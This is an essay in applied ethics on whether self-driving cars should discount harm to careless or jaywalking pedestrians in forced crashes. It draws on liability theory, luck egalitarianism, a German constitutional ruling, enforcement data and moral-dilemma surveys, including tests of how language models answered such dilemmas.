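The sixth step matters because people may be allowed to favour themselves. Kauppinen imagines Sherry, a careful driver whose car careens toward a sunbather. She can save him only by steering into a ravine. She is slightly liable and he isn't, so the presumption is that she should steer away. But many philosophers think morality lets people give their own lives some priority, and Kauppinen leaves open whether Sherry may therefore let the car continue. A stranger controlling the car remotely could not appeal to that priority and would have to send it into the ravine. In Kauppinen's argument, the programmer of Jerry's car is meant to be in the same position as the stranger.

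Programmers work for companies that want to sell cars. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) gives reasons to doubt that firms will follow an ethical restriction that reduces their profits, since they typically base their decisions on what customers want. So the programmer may well not be neutral, but this doesn't show that she shouldn't be, because a company's wish to please its customers gives Janey no reason to accept a greater risk.

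A company might instead claim that it has a special obligation to its passengers, since the fifth step allows an exception for such obligations. A bus company does owe its passengers some things it doesn't owe strangers, such as sound seats and working doors. But a duty to look after someone doesn't usually include permission to endanger outsiders for her sake. A bodyguard, for example, may not push a passer-by in front of a bullet to save his client.

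Another way around the sixth step is to let users choose the setting and claim the same permission as Sherry. Kauppinen objects that Sherry would have to accept almost certain death, while a user who accepts the setting in advance takes on only a minute chance of dying, which morality can reasonably demand. So a person may sometimes be permitted to do something for herself even though nobody may program a car to do it for her. In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert (2023) raises the opposite possibility, that delegating a harmful act to an AI system could make it permissible when it ordinarily wouldn't be.

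The sixth step seems sound as a requirement on programmers. The first step is the weak one, at least for passengers. A car could still have good reason to spare Janey, because she is in a park and is entitled to expect no cars there, but that reason has little to do with whether Jerry was responsible for the danger.

### People who threaten nobody

McMahan's driver is about to kill someone, whereas the three friends in Reckless threaten nobody. Sven is in no danger unless Ricky steers at him. Kauppinen admits this difference, and it may be enough to defeat the comparison with self-defence.

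In *Defensive Liability*, Burri (2021) argues that liability to defensive harm comes from the enforcement of rights. When a serial killer attacks someone, the victim may fight back because the killer is about to violate her right not to be killed, whether or not it would be fairer overall for him to die. If a person loses protection against harm only by threatening to violate a right, the friends still have theirs. On an account Helen Frowe outlined for a Stockholm University colloquium, force counts as defensive only if it is a means of averting a threat. Hitting the friends isn't a means of saving Sven, who would be just as safe if they weren't there.

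Kauppinen answers that his argument is about distributing unavoidable harm fairly, which fits accidents even better than self-defence. He has to say something like this because he suspects that Sherry is too careful to be liable to defensive harm, yet still thinks she is liable to accidental harm. But an argument from fairness depends on Burri's five conditions. If liability is instead a matter of enforcing rights, it doesn't depend on those conditions, but it also doesn't extend to the friends. Kauppinen's account therefore has a problem on either view of liability.

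His best reply may be that the friends do endanger Sven, though indirectly. McMahan thinks a person can be liable without directly causing a threat. He imagines an official whose dishonest legal arguments make it possible for others to torture an innocent woman. If she could prevent the torture only by harming the official, she would not wrong him by harming him. But a murderer's mother isn't liable for her son's crimes, although he wouldn't exist without her. People who leap in front of trucks are more like the official than the mother, because they can expect drivers to swerve, and drivers who swerve sometimes hit people on sidewalks.

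This works for human drivers, who swerve by reflex, but less well for a machine. If every car stayed in its lane, the friends' jump would endanger only themselves and perhaps the people in the cars. They would put Sven at risk only if cars followed the rule that Kauppinen rejects. So the friends' liability has to come from leaving the car with no harmless option, even when its rule guarantees that the harm will fall on them, and not simply from endangering Sven.

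The comparison with self-defence is more convincing in another of Kauppinen's cases, where two people push a third into the path of a car. He thinks the driver must hit the two rather than the one, if possible. The pushers have violated their victim's right, and steering at them protects that victim.

### A small lapse and a death

Even if a careless pedestrian is liable to some harm, death seems far too severe for stepping off a kerb at the wrong moment. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin raise a similar worry about a man who drives 10 miles per hour too fast and kills a child who runs into the street. If no child had appeared, people would have thought his speeding a minor fault. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin find it absurd that luck should count for nothing when a driver is faultless but for so much when he is slightly careless. The same objection could be made about pedestrians who cross on red, since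 thousands do so every day and get home safely.

The reply is that liability isn't punishment. The claim is that somebody will die and the pedestrians have the weaker complaint, not that they deserve to die. This seems right when the choice is between one careless person and one innocent person. A slight difference can settle a choice between two equal harms, as McMahan thinks it does between his driver and the pedestrian.

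A slight difference can't justify as much when the harms are unequal or there are more people on one side. In Reckless, three people die to spare one. If we express Kauppinen's verdict as a discount, each friend's death must count for less than a third of Sven's. Kauppinen also gives the example of three robbers trying to kill a woman for her wallet, and it is easy to agree that she may kill all three. But the friends are, in his words, "just kids having fun". Suppose that Jerry's car is a driverless minibus with twelve passengers, each of whom chose to ride. If the duty to shift risk takes precedence over minimising harm, the minibus should crash into the ravine to spare one sunbather, unless twelve deaths count as a catastrophe that overrides the presumption. Few people would accept that, because the passengers are only slightly liable.

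Kauppinen's random choice makes the outcome reflect the degree of liability, but it doesn't minimize deaths. With his odds of 4/5 and 1/5, a car in the sidewalk case would give the pedestrian a 20 percent chance of dying and each person in the road an 80 percent chance. On average 1.8 people would die, compared with one if the car always steered onto the sidewalk and two if it never did. Another option is a graded discount, and *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) includes a term that lowers the weight of risks to road users who are responsible for them. Either approach is easier to defend than strict precedence for people who aren't liable, but both need some way to measure responsibility, and Kauppinen doubts that machines can judge it.

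The proportionality objection is even stronger if the company operating the car skipped maintenance. The company is then much more responsible for the danger than the two pedestrians who crossed on red, but the car can't shift the risk of death to a company. Kauppinen's principle counts only people to whom the risk can be shifted. The pedestrians are the only liable people in that group, so they would bear all the risk.

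## Whether counting some harms for less denies equal worth

Suppose a self-driving car gives each of the two people at the red signal a weight of 0.4. Their deaths then add up to 0.8, while the death of the pedestrian on the sidewalk counts as 1, so the car stays in its lane and kills them both. Their families could well ask why two lives counted for less than one. Their objection has three steps:

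1. Everyone's life has equal worth, including the lives of careless people.
2. A machine that multiplies a careless person's death by a number below 1 treats that person's life as worth less than other people's.
3. Such a machine therefore denies that everyone's life has equal worth.

The usual reply rejects the second step, because people of equal worth can have claims of different strength. Suppose a swimming teacher has only one float and sees two people in trouble, a stranger and a pupil she has promised to watch. Throwing the float to the pupil doesn't imply that the stranger's life is worth less, because the pupil has a claim on her that the stranger lacks. Kauppinen's point that a liable person needn't deserve harm belongs to the same line of thought.

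This reply works only if the weight depends on what people did or were entitled to expect, not on who they are. A woman who gets full weight on the sidewalk must get the lower weight if she later crosses on red. Giving foreigners less weight would fail this test, because the lower weight would apply to them wherever they were. Germany's rules on automated driving forbid weighting people by personal characteristics.

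### A number multiplied by a death

The reply is harder to defend once the weight is written into software, because most of a car's decisions trade someone's safety against time or comfort, not against another person's life. Suppose an operator programs a car to accept a one-second delay whenever this lowers somebody's chance of dying by at least one in ten million. If a careless pedestrian is given a weight of 0.4, the car accepts the same delay for him only when it lowers his chance of dying by at least 2.5 in ten million. Nobody with a stronger claim benefits from the lower weight. It only lets the passengers arrive a second earlier, so the car does treat the pedestrian's life as worth less.

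If only the stranger were in trouble, the swimming teacher could not withhold the float on the grounds that she had promised him nothing. The weakness of a claim matters only when it competes with a stronger one. Designers would therefore have to apply the discount only when sparing the careless person puts someone else in comparable danger. They can't do this by giving each person a single fixed weight.

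Even in those choices, giving some harms a weight of zero is indefensible. Like the Forfeiture View, it would let people die to spare someone else a bruise, and it is hard to see in what sense their lives would still count.

If a harm to a careless person counts for a fraction of the same harm to a careful one, the size of that fraction matters a great deal. A designer who picks 0.9 has to defend little more than a way of breaking ties. At 0.09, the car would let eleven careless people die to spare one careful person. The designer may still believe their lives have equal worth, but crossing on red hardly weakens a person's claim to protection that much.

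### The hijacked aircraft

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a similar problem in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. Parliament had authorised the armed forces to shoot down hijacked planes that attackers meant to use as weapons. The court declared the provision void because the federal parliament lacked the power to pass it, and because shooting down innocent passengers and crew would violate their right to life and their dignity. It reasoned that they can't escape, and that a state that kills them to save others treats them as mere objects.

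The court rejected the argument that people who board a plane consent to the state shooting it down if attackers seize it. It called this assumption "an entirely preposterous fiction", or "no more than an unrealistic fiction" in an older translation published by the German Federal Constitutional Court (2006). The court also rejected the argument that the passengers were probably going to die anyway. It held that the constitution protects a life regardless of how long it will last, and added that nobody on the ground could usually be sure that the passengers were doomed. The state's duty to protect people on the ground didn't justify shooting down the plane either, because the state may fulfil that duty only by constitutional means.

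By the same reasoning, pedestrians who accept the ordinary risks of traffic don't agree to let a car choose to hit them when its brakes fail. The passengers had done nothing careless, so the judgment doesn't apply to the separate argument that the two people at the red signal have a weaker complaint because they could easily have waited.

The court's reasoning about a plane with only attackers on board is more relevant here. It found that shooting down such a plane would respect the attackers' dignity, because the state would be holding them to account for events they had set in motion. They had made the state's action necessary and could avert it at any time by giving up their plan. The court wrote that this "lowers the weight of the fundamental rights interference". The attackers thus have the same dignity as everyone else but less protection against this act, which is what the reply about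 claims requires.

However, hijackers intend to kill and can still stop, while the two people crossing on red intend no harm and, once the car is about to hit them, are as helpless as the passengers. The judgment supports the idea that a person's claim can weaken without any loss of worth, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary carelessness weakens a claim much.

The court's ruling also doesn't settle which way the car should steer. A government that leaves the plane alone doesn't kill anyone itself, whereas a car without brakes will kill someone whatever it does. The statute before the court authorised the state to kill "uninvolved, innocent people". A law that ordered cars to steer onto occupied sidewalks would resemble that statute more closely than one that ordered them to stay in their lanes.

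### Anderson's uninsured driver

Kauppinen's contrast between option luck and brute luck comes from luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unfair when they result from brute luck but may be fair when they result from people's own choices. In 1999 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objected that a society following this view would abandon people whose gambles go wrong.

In Anderson's example, an uninsured driver makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. Witnesses report that he was at fault, and the ambulance crew, finding that he has no insurance, leaves him to die by the road. On the most severe version of luck egalitarianism, which Anderson attributes to Eric Rakowski, the crew does him no injustice. To meet the objection that an ambulance crew cannot judge fault at the scene, Anderson continues the story in a hospital, where the driver is on a respirator and a judicial hearing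 has established that he caused the crash through his own fault. On this view, he still has no claim of justice to further treatment. If he survives but loses his sight, the view also permits the post office to turn away his guide dog while admitting the dog of someone born blind.

Some luck egalitarians respond by making insurance compulsory, to protect imprudent people from themselves. Anderson finds this insulting because it implies that citizens are too stupid to run their own lives. Another response is that some outcomes are so awful that nobody deserves them. Anderson accepts the spirit of this but thinks it leads away from luck egalitarianism, toward a list of goods that a society guarantees to everyone. A negligent driver may suffer more from her son's death in the crash than from going without surgery on her leg, but society owes her the surgery and no compensation for his death.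 Critics in this tradition, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* calls relational egalitarians, think justice is about whether people relate to one another as equals.

Protection against being run over seems at least as basic as treatment afterwards, so it presumably belongs on the list. Anderson's objection then applies directly to a car that brakes later for someone crossing on red, but less directly to a forced choice. Saving the uninsured driver would take a hospital bed and some money, whereas Kauppinen shifts harm to a responsible person only when somebody must suffer it. Anderson holds that carelessness can't cancel a person's protection, but that leaves open what should happen when two people need the same protection and only one can have it.

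Anderson also imagines the letters that officials would have to send with compensation cheques, telling people they are being paid because they are untalented or ugly. Imagining such letters is useful for autonomous cars too. If a car had to hit either a jaywalking man or a woman on the sidewalk, and it killed the man, its operator could explain this choice to his family and write that he could have avoided the danger by waiting, while she could do nothing about it. The family might disagree, but the letter wouldn't deny that his life mattered. If the car had instead hit him to save its passengers a second, it would be hard to justify this by his jaywalking without suggesting that his life mattered less.

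### Whom to treat and whom to endanger

Emergency departments usually ignore fault, so if a drunk driver arrives with worse injuries than the person he hit, the staff treat him first. A rule that gave lower priority to anyone who had knowingly taken a risk would also apply to people such as Ian Crozier, a doctor who went to Sierra Leone in 2014 to treat Ebola patients and caught the disease.

One reason to ignore fault is that people could have avoided nearly all their injuries. Scanlon (2019), in *Health Care and Responsibility*, argues that limiting people's claims to care by how much control they had "proves too much". Motorcyclists could avoid injuries by not riding, but everyone else could also avoid some by not walking near traffic. Scanlon proposes asking which activities people should be able to do without losing their claim to care, and thinks the answer depends on how strong their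 reasons for doing them are. People have strong reasons to walk to work or school. The friends who raced each other home in front of Ricky's truck had a weaker reason, which was to have fun.

Scanlon does give choice a role when there aren't enough kidneys for everyone who needs one. Suppose officials announce that people whose behaviour leads to kidney failure will have lower priority for a transplant. Some people will then change their behaviour, so fewer will need kidneys. Scanlon thinks this can make the policy better than a lottery, although he warns against exaggerating the role of choice in health care. *Sufficient Responsibility* reaches the related conclusion that responsibility may count when ignoring it would leave someone who isn't responsible without enough health, but only if the responsible person had enough control and avoidably failed to respond to good reasons.

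A forced crash is more like a shortage of kidneys than an ordinary day in an emergency department, because the car can't protect everyone. Triage therefore doesn't show that fault should never matter in a crash. But Scanlon's deterrence argument for the kidney policy applies poorly to crashes. Anyone who crosses on red already risks being hit by an ordinary car, and the chance that a car will lose its brakes and have to choose between her and somebody else is tiny by comparison. If the larger danger doesn't deter her, a published policy of giving less weight to her injuries won't either. Such a policy would have to be justified by fairness between the people at risk.

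A pedestrian's claim not to be run down is usually stronger than a patient's claim to be treated. If a man doesn't lose his hospital bed for being careless, it seems odd that he should lose his safety on the road for it. This argument is convincing whenever the car can spare him without putting anyone else at risk. It doesn't help him in the sidewalk case, because the woman on the sidewalk has the same claim not to be run down.

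But a doctor who treats one patient doesn't injure the other, whereas the car injures whoever it hits. That is a reason to demand better evidence that someone is at fault before the car counts harm to them for less. A transplant committee can also take weeks to decide and hear from the patient, while the car has perhaps a second and can't correct a mistake.

### Streets without crossings

People don't all have the same chance to cross safely. According to *Jaywalking in California* (Santos, Lutzker and Griswold, 2026), wide main roads with few crosswalks encourage people to cross between junctions, particularly in neighbourhoods that have received little investment. Pedestrian deaths in the United States reached a 40-year high in 2022. Black pedestrians die at several times the rate of white pedestrians, and deaths are also disproportionately high in poorer neighbourhoods. Santos and colleagues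 consider street design a likely cause of these disparities.

Giving less weight to harm suffered by people who cross away from a crosswalk would add to this inequality, even if the rule didn't mention race or income. Suppose people in one district make 1 percent of their crossings away from a crosswalk, while people in another district, where crosswalks are far apart, make 20 percent of theirs that way. If those crossings had a weight of 0.5 and all others a weight of 1, the average weight would be 0.995 in the first district and 0.9 in the second. Residents of the second district would count for almost a tenth less when crossing the road, mainly because their city hadn't painted enough crosswalks.

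Scanlon asks whether the chance to avoid harm was as much protection as a person could reasonably ask for, and this gives a reason to exempt many of these people, whose position is much like that of the commuter whose nearest crossing was a forty-minute walk away. Exempting people who had no reasonable alternative would remove most of the difference between the two districts, but the car would need data on how far away the nearest crosswalk was, whether its signal worked, and whether this particular person could walk that far.

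Police have enforced jaywalking laws very unevenly, which is a problem for designers who might prefer to use the law as a test because it is written down. The New York City Council's *Decriminalizing Everyday Behavior* reports only 867 summonses in 2024, in a city of more than 8 million people. Black people received 62 percent of them and Hispanic people 31 percent, and the Council found no evidence that these groups did over 90 percent of the city's jaywalking. Five police precincts were in the top quarter for summonses but the bottom quarter for crashes involving pedestrians. Streetsblog California's *Why Jaywalking Reform Is an Unhoused Rights Issue* (2024) reports that 41 percent of jaywalking stops in Washington state involved someone without a home.

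These figures measure who gets a ticket, not who crosses carelessly, so they don't show that a car would share the bias. A car that detected people crossing on red would detect them whatever their race. But if a company trained its software on police records to recognise careless pedestrians, its results would partly reflect whom the police stop.

Several American lawmakers have since changed the rules:

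| Place | Change |
|---|---|
| Virginia | Police may not stop someone just for jaywalking |
| Nevada | Jaywalking is no longer a misdemeanour |
| California | Police may stop a pedestrian only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of collision |
| New York City | Crossing outside a crosswalk or against the signal is legal |

Disability Rights California's *Racial Justice, Pedestrian Safety Fuel Jaywalking Debate* describes the changes in Virginia and Nevada and the opposing view that tickets discourage people from endangering themselves while pedestrian deaths are rising. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a first bill in 2021, although he agreed that police were using jaywalking laws "as a pretext to stop people of color", according to the UC Institute of Transportation Studies' *Evaluating the Safety Effects of Decriminalizing Jaywalking on California Streets*.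 He signed a narrower bill in 2022. New York's bill became law in autumn 2024 without the mayor's signature (Carrier Management, 2024). Its sponsor, Mercedes Narcisse, argued that "every New Yorker jaywalks".

New York's reform shows why breaking the law is a poor reason to discount a harm. Under such a rule, harm to a person crossing against the signal would have counted for less before the reform and in full after it, though her danger was the same and her alternative just as easy.

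California's rule, quoted in Vote Smart's *Limits Police Enforcement of Prohibition on Pedestrian Jaywalking*, is a better model because it concerns danger that a careful person would notice. Designers who adopted it for cars would have to apply it to the moment when someone steps into the road. The two people at the red signal might then keep their full weight, because a careful person wouldn't have seen any immediate danger if the car was still far enough away for working brakes to stop it.

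The fact that some streets are less safe to cross than others also affects what kind of responsibility should count. Burri thinks that people's choices can make them liable only where opportunities are substantively equal, and suggests that culpability may be a better basis if liability is to hold in both just and unjust societies. A man who jumps in front of cars to film them swerving toward other people is culpable on any street, but a woman who crosses six lanes because her city built no crosswalk is not, and neither are most people who hurry across on a red signal when the road looks empty.

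### Extra protection instead of a discount

Equal worth rules out giving a person's harm no weight, counting it for less when only time or comfort is at stake, and counting it for less just because the person was jaywalking. It also rules out treating people as though they had agreed to let a car kill them. It does not rule out counting a careless person's harm for somewhat less in a forced choice, if she had a safe and easy alternative and sparing her would put someone with a stronger claim in similar danger.

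Designers could have the car make the same forced choices without discounting anyone. If they give the pedestrian on the sidewalk a weight of 2.5 and each person in the road a weight of 1, the ratio is the same as with 1 and 0.4, and the car still stays in its lane. The two sets of weights differ in ordinary driving, such as when slowing down would delay the passengers by a second. With the higher weights, the people in the road count fully, and the car takes extra care near the sidewalk.

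Giving one person extra weight lowers everyone else's relative weight when the car compares people with one another, and the extra weight then still needs a justification in terms of claims. It doesn't lower anyone else's weight when the car compares a person's safety with a delay, which is where the discount most clearly made a life count for less.

But designers couldn't give the extra weight only to people on sidewalks, because people in districts without sidewalks would then never receive it, and they may need it most.

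## What people judge in experiments and surveys

Extra weight for people on sidewalks would be easier to defend if ordinary people thought being on a sidewalk made a moral difference. The virtual-reality experiment in which 85 percent of drivers swerved onto the sidewalk partly tested this. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) predicted that drivers would protect people on the sidewalk, who expect to be safe there. They described people who step into the street as "implicitly giving consent to the finite risk of being injured". They also thought Germans might have absorbed a reluctance to drive on sidewalks, because the law punishes it.

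### Four seconds in the fog

The 189 participants, whose average age was 24, wore headsets and drove at 36 km/h through fog, which left them four seconds to see who was ahead and pick a lane. In the sidewalk scenes, one man stood on the sidewalk and a group of men stood in a one-way street. The group had two to six men according to the results section, but up to seven according to the methods section. For comparison, the participants also drove along an ordinary two-lane road with one man in one lane and two, four or six in the other.

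On the two-lane road, almost everyone hit the single man. Of the 189 drivers, 7 hit the larger group when it had two people, 12 when it had four, and 7 when it had six. With the sidewalk, most drivers still spared the larger group at every size. Faulhaber and colleagues then fitted models in which behaviour changes once the group reaches a certain size, and the best fit put the change between two and three. The minority who stayed in the street was noticeably larger when two men stood there than when three or more did. Faulhaber and colleagues called the effect of the sidewalk "surprisingly small".

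With two men in the street, about 4 percent of drivers hit the pair on the two-lane road, compared with about 15 percent when the alternative was the sidewalk. Some of that increase may be due to where the car started. On the two-lane road the computer chose the starting lane at random, but in the sidewalk scenes the car always started in the street, so a driver who froze or disliked swerving hit the pair.

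The experiment could also have missed a fairly strong preference for sparing the man on the sidewalk, because it included no choice between one man there and one man in the street. Suppose a driver gives each person in the street a weight *w* and the man on the sidewalk a weight of 1, and swerves to spare *n* people whenever *n* × *w* is greater than 1. With two people in the street, she swerves at any weight above 0.5, so a driver who counts their deaths at 0.6 makes the same choice as one who counts everybody equally. A driver with a weight of 0.4 stays in the street for two people (0.8) and swerves for three (1.2), which is the pattern found in the fitted model. The results are therefore good evidence that most of these drivers would reject a prohibition on entering an occupied sidewalk, or a discount of more than half on deaths in the street, but little evidence against a smaller discount.

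Participants also probably did not think of the men in the street as having consented to anything. The men were just standing there, and as far as a driver could tell, they might have been crossing lawfully or helping someone who had fallen. The experiment varied where people were, and the researchers interpreted this as a difference in consent. Location also mattered less than age, since most drivers hit an adult on the sidewalk to spare a child in the street. Some participants said afterwards that the car had been too slow to kill anyone, so not all of them were making the life-and-death choice the researchers intended.

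### Lawful and unlawful pedestrians

In the Moral Machine, an online survey with some 40 million answers, each user saw two possible outcomes of a crash and clicked on the one they thought was better. The software randomly gave the pedestrians a green or a red signal. Awad and colleagues then calculated how much each feature changed a group's probability of being spared, averaged over all the other features. Being young rather than elderly raised that probability by 0.49.

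In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad et al. (2018) called the preference for sparing lawful pedestrians "moderate" and showed its size only as a bar in a chart. Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, use the same data as a benchmark and put the preference at 0.3 to 0.4. They give 0.6 to 0.7 for sparing the larger group and only 0.1 for sparing pedestrians over passengers. An effect of 0.35 would mean that users choosing between a lawful and an unlawful group spared the lawful one about two times in three. Crossing legally therefore matters a good deal to users, but less than the number of people at risk or their age.

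The preference was about equally strong in the three cultural clusters that Awad and colleagues labelled Western, Eastern and Southern, but it varied more between individual countries. Users in richer countries, and in countries with stronger rule of law, were harder on people who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues suggest that people elsewhere are used to seeing rules broken without punishment. Another possibility is that they are used to streets without crossings, and know that a pedestrian who breaks the rule often has no better way to get across. Only the second explanation gives a reason to think that the pedestrian's complaint keeps its full strength, and we can't tell from the correlation which is right.

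Awad and colleagues also infer that the German ethics commission's rule against sacrificing "non-involved parties" may not suit every country. That inference is weak because both groups of pedestrians in these dilemmas are in the road, and Hübner and White have criticized such surveys for leaving out uninvolved people. Someone could be very tolerant of jaywalkers and still object to a car that drives onto a sidewalk.

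### Why a red signal is a poor test of accepted danger

The Moral Machine varied whether pedestrians were crossing legally, which is different from whether they had knowingly taken a chance, so its result doesn't show that people discount harm to anyone who took one. The software assigned signals without regard to who was crossing, so some of the "unlawful" pedestrians were babies, who can't accept a risk. An adult who sees a car approaching much too fast and steps out anyway because his signal is green has knowingly taken a chance without breaking any rule. The pictures also don't show whether anyone noticed the signal or how long the wait would have been, and by Scanlon's reasoning the length of the wait matters a great deal.

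Users may have been reacting to what they thought of the person. In the choices between a person and a dog reported in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), people spared an ordinary man 89 percent of the time if he was crossing legally and 81 percent if he was crossing illegally. They spared a criminal who was crossing legally only 65 percent of the time. A criminal who crosses legally has accepted no more danger than anyone else who does, so this 24-point drop probably reflects a view about what criminals deserve. Some of the 8-point drop for jaywalking could likewise reflect a view about what jaywalkers deserve. If so, that part of the drop doesn't support Kauppinen or McMahan, who both insist that a person can be liable to harm without deserving it.

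In *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, Huang (2019) found evidence that the mere presence of a law can also shift people's moral intuitions about sacrificing a driverless car's passenger. In the scenario, the car swerves around a falling tree and heads for two cyclists, whom it can spare only by swerving again and crashing with its passenger inside. A red signal might similarly make one outcome look more legitimate, regardless of what the pedestrians knew.

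A proper test of accepted danger would have to keep everyone's legal position the same and change only what they knew and what else they could have done. For example, participants could judge a crash on a private test track where visitors on one side had read that the cars' brakes were experimental, and visitors on the other side had a written assurance that no cars would run that day. Another version could give the warned visitors a safe viewing platform that they chose not to use. If participants' choices changed only in the second version, that would support Scanlon's emphasis on opportunity over the Forfeiture View.

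Experiments on blame are of limited help because they mostly concern the driver. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault for harm by generative AI, cites two opposing findings about automated driving. In one, people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human when both had made mistakes. In the other, they blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. It is also possible for a juror to blame a jaywalker for a crash and still think the car should have done everything possible to avoid hitting him.

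### When equal treatment is an option

The Moral Machine made users choose between two groups, with no option to say that a feature such as sex shouldn't count. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested the effect of adding that option. They divided 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two conditions and asked one question about each feature. In the first condition, people had to say which of two groups a self-driving car should kill. In the second, they could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7 percent saved the women, but 97.9 percent of those given the third option chose equal treatment.

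Equal treatment was the most popular answer for every feature except the number of people, but the result for whether pedestrians were obeying the law depended on the wording. The equal-treatment option, unlike the other two, did not mention killing, so Bigman and Gray ran a second study with 843 Americans in which that option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and status (84.7 percent), but 53.1 percent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

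Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, take this as a sign of how much framing matters. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points between the two studies on half of the questions, and they suspect that harsher wording, such as a car that should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", would lower it further. They also published answers from 585,531 Moral Machine users who set a slider for each feature, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Users tended to choose the midpoint for status, although their earlier choices had favoured people of high status. They still clearly favoured people who crossed legally.

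The sliders started at an estimate based on each user's earlier choices, which may have nudged people towards repeating those choices. Awad and colleagues checked this by looking only at users who had moved the relevant slider, and found the same pattern. Users had just judged 13 crashes in which somebody had to die, whereas Bigman and Gray's participants were thinking about general policy.

Many people therefore seem to want a car to ignore traits such as gender and status but not whether someone obeyed the law. This fits the earlier reply that a weight can respect equal worth if it depends on conduct. But opinion is close to evenly split once the question mentions killing, and Bigman and Gray asked only which group to spare, not how much weight lawfulness should get. Someone in the 53.1 percent might want it only to break a tie between one lawful and one unlawful pedestrian.

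### Starr's thousand-to-one ratio

A much older line of research infers people's attitudes from the risks they live with. The engineer Chauncey Starr argued that societies find an acceptable balance between the benefits and dangers of technology by trial and error, so accident statistics should reveal that balance. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones.

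Starr estimated the risk of death from several activities and the monetary value of their benefits. He plotted risk against benefit, with separate curves for voluntary and involuntary activities. For the same benefit, the risk on the voluntary curve was about 1,000 times higher.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, tried to reproduce Starr's result from the same data. The involuntary curve was based on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point was arbitrary. Otway and Cohen left it out and fitted the curves by computer. Voluntary risk then rose with roughly the 1.8th power of the benefit, and involuntary risk with roughly the sixth power.

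The ratio between two such curves can't be constant. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio proportional to *B*^(1.8 − 6), or *B*^(−4.2), which shrinks by a factor of about 18 each time the benefit doubles. Beyond the point where the curves cross, people would appear to accept larger involuntary risks than voluntary ones, which isn't believable either. Otway and Cohen themselves say that there are too few points to justify fitted curves, and that moving a single point changes the curves a lot. For instance, Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, while another reasonable method gave about $100. They conclude that any numerical ratio based on these data is speculative, though they accept that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk seem to matter.

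When researchers later asked people to rate hazards directly, voluntariness proved hard to isolate. People rated nuclear power as involuntary, but also as unfamiliar, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, and any of these could explain why they tolerate less risk from it. Starr's sorting is also debatable, because he put motor vehicles on the involuntary curve, while Kauppinen's argument about Jerry depends on people choosing to use cars.

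Starr studied how much risk people accept, not how much their deaths should count, so even a reliable ratio would not establish how a machine should weigh harms. If designers turned the ratio into a weight of 0.001, a car would kill 999 people who had knowingly entered danger to spare one who had not. The ratio is more relevant to risk limits, where officials decide how much danger to allow for participants and how much for everyone else.

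### Language models

Carmakers are investigating whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could help drive vehicles, so researchers have tested these models on the Moral Machine's dilemmas. Ahmad and Takemoto gave each of 52 models between 5,000 and 50,000 written scenarios and measured how much a pedestrian's crossing legally affected the model's choices, using the same method as for people.

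| Who chose | Effect of crossing legally |
|---|---|
| Moral Machine users | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| OpenAI's GPT-3.5, March 2023 version | 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5, later versions | About 0 |
| GPT-4 | 0.6 |
| Most GPT-4o models | 0.8 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |
| Meta's largest Llama 3 models | 0.5 |
| Google's Gemma models | About 0 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024 and have since been replaced, so the figures don't describe current systems, but how widely they vary is still instructive. One update to GPT-3.5 removed a strong preference for sparing lawful pedestrians. A manufacturer that relied on such a model could find that a routine software update had changed its cars' policy on jaywalkers.

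Most of the models that had a preference had a stronger one than people do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the models' preferences as almost deterministic and human answers as more graded. It also reports that the models' preferences vary with the language of the prompt. A model can exaggerate a human preference just by always siding with the majority. If two thirds of people would spare the lawful group, the effect among people is about 0.33. A model that always spares that group has an effect of 1, and the third of people who disagreed have no influence on its choices.

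Larger models come closer to human answers overall. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 configurations and found that a tenfold increase in size reduces the distance from human preferences by about 21 percent. The distance combines all nine features, so it can be small even when a model differs greatly from people on one of them. Suppose a model matched people perfectly on eight features but had an effect of 0.8 for lawfulness where people have 0.4. Its distance would be 0.4, smaller than that of any of the 52 earlier models, yet it would count jaywalking against a pedestrian twice as heavily as people do. Takemoto also points out that the benchmark is the average answer of a mostly Western group of users, not a universal moral standard.

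### Popular choices as moral evidence

Even a model that matched people's judgments exactly would reproduce their mistakes. Noah Goodall said in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* that Moral Machine users "suggest some unethical actions such as prioritizing dogs over criminals". When the choice was directly between a criminal and a dog, most people spared the criminal, but more than a fifth spared the dog, and it would be absurd to program a car to take their view into account.

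Bigman and Gray make the same point with an imaginary survey that forces people to choose between killing a black person and a white person. The answers might reveal racial bias, but nobody would treat that as a reason to build racist cars. The case shows that we already reject some popular preferences on principle. The preference for sparing lawful pedestrians likewise deserves little weight if it comes from contempt for rule-breakers, but more if it comes from the thought that the rule-breakers could easily have waited. A survey that records only which group people spare doesn't show which reason they had.

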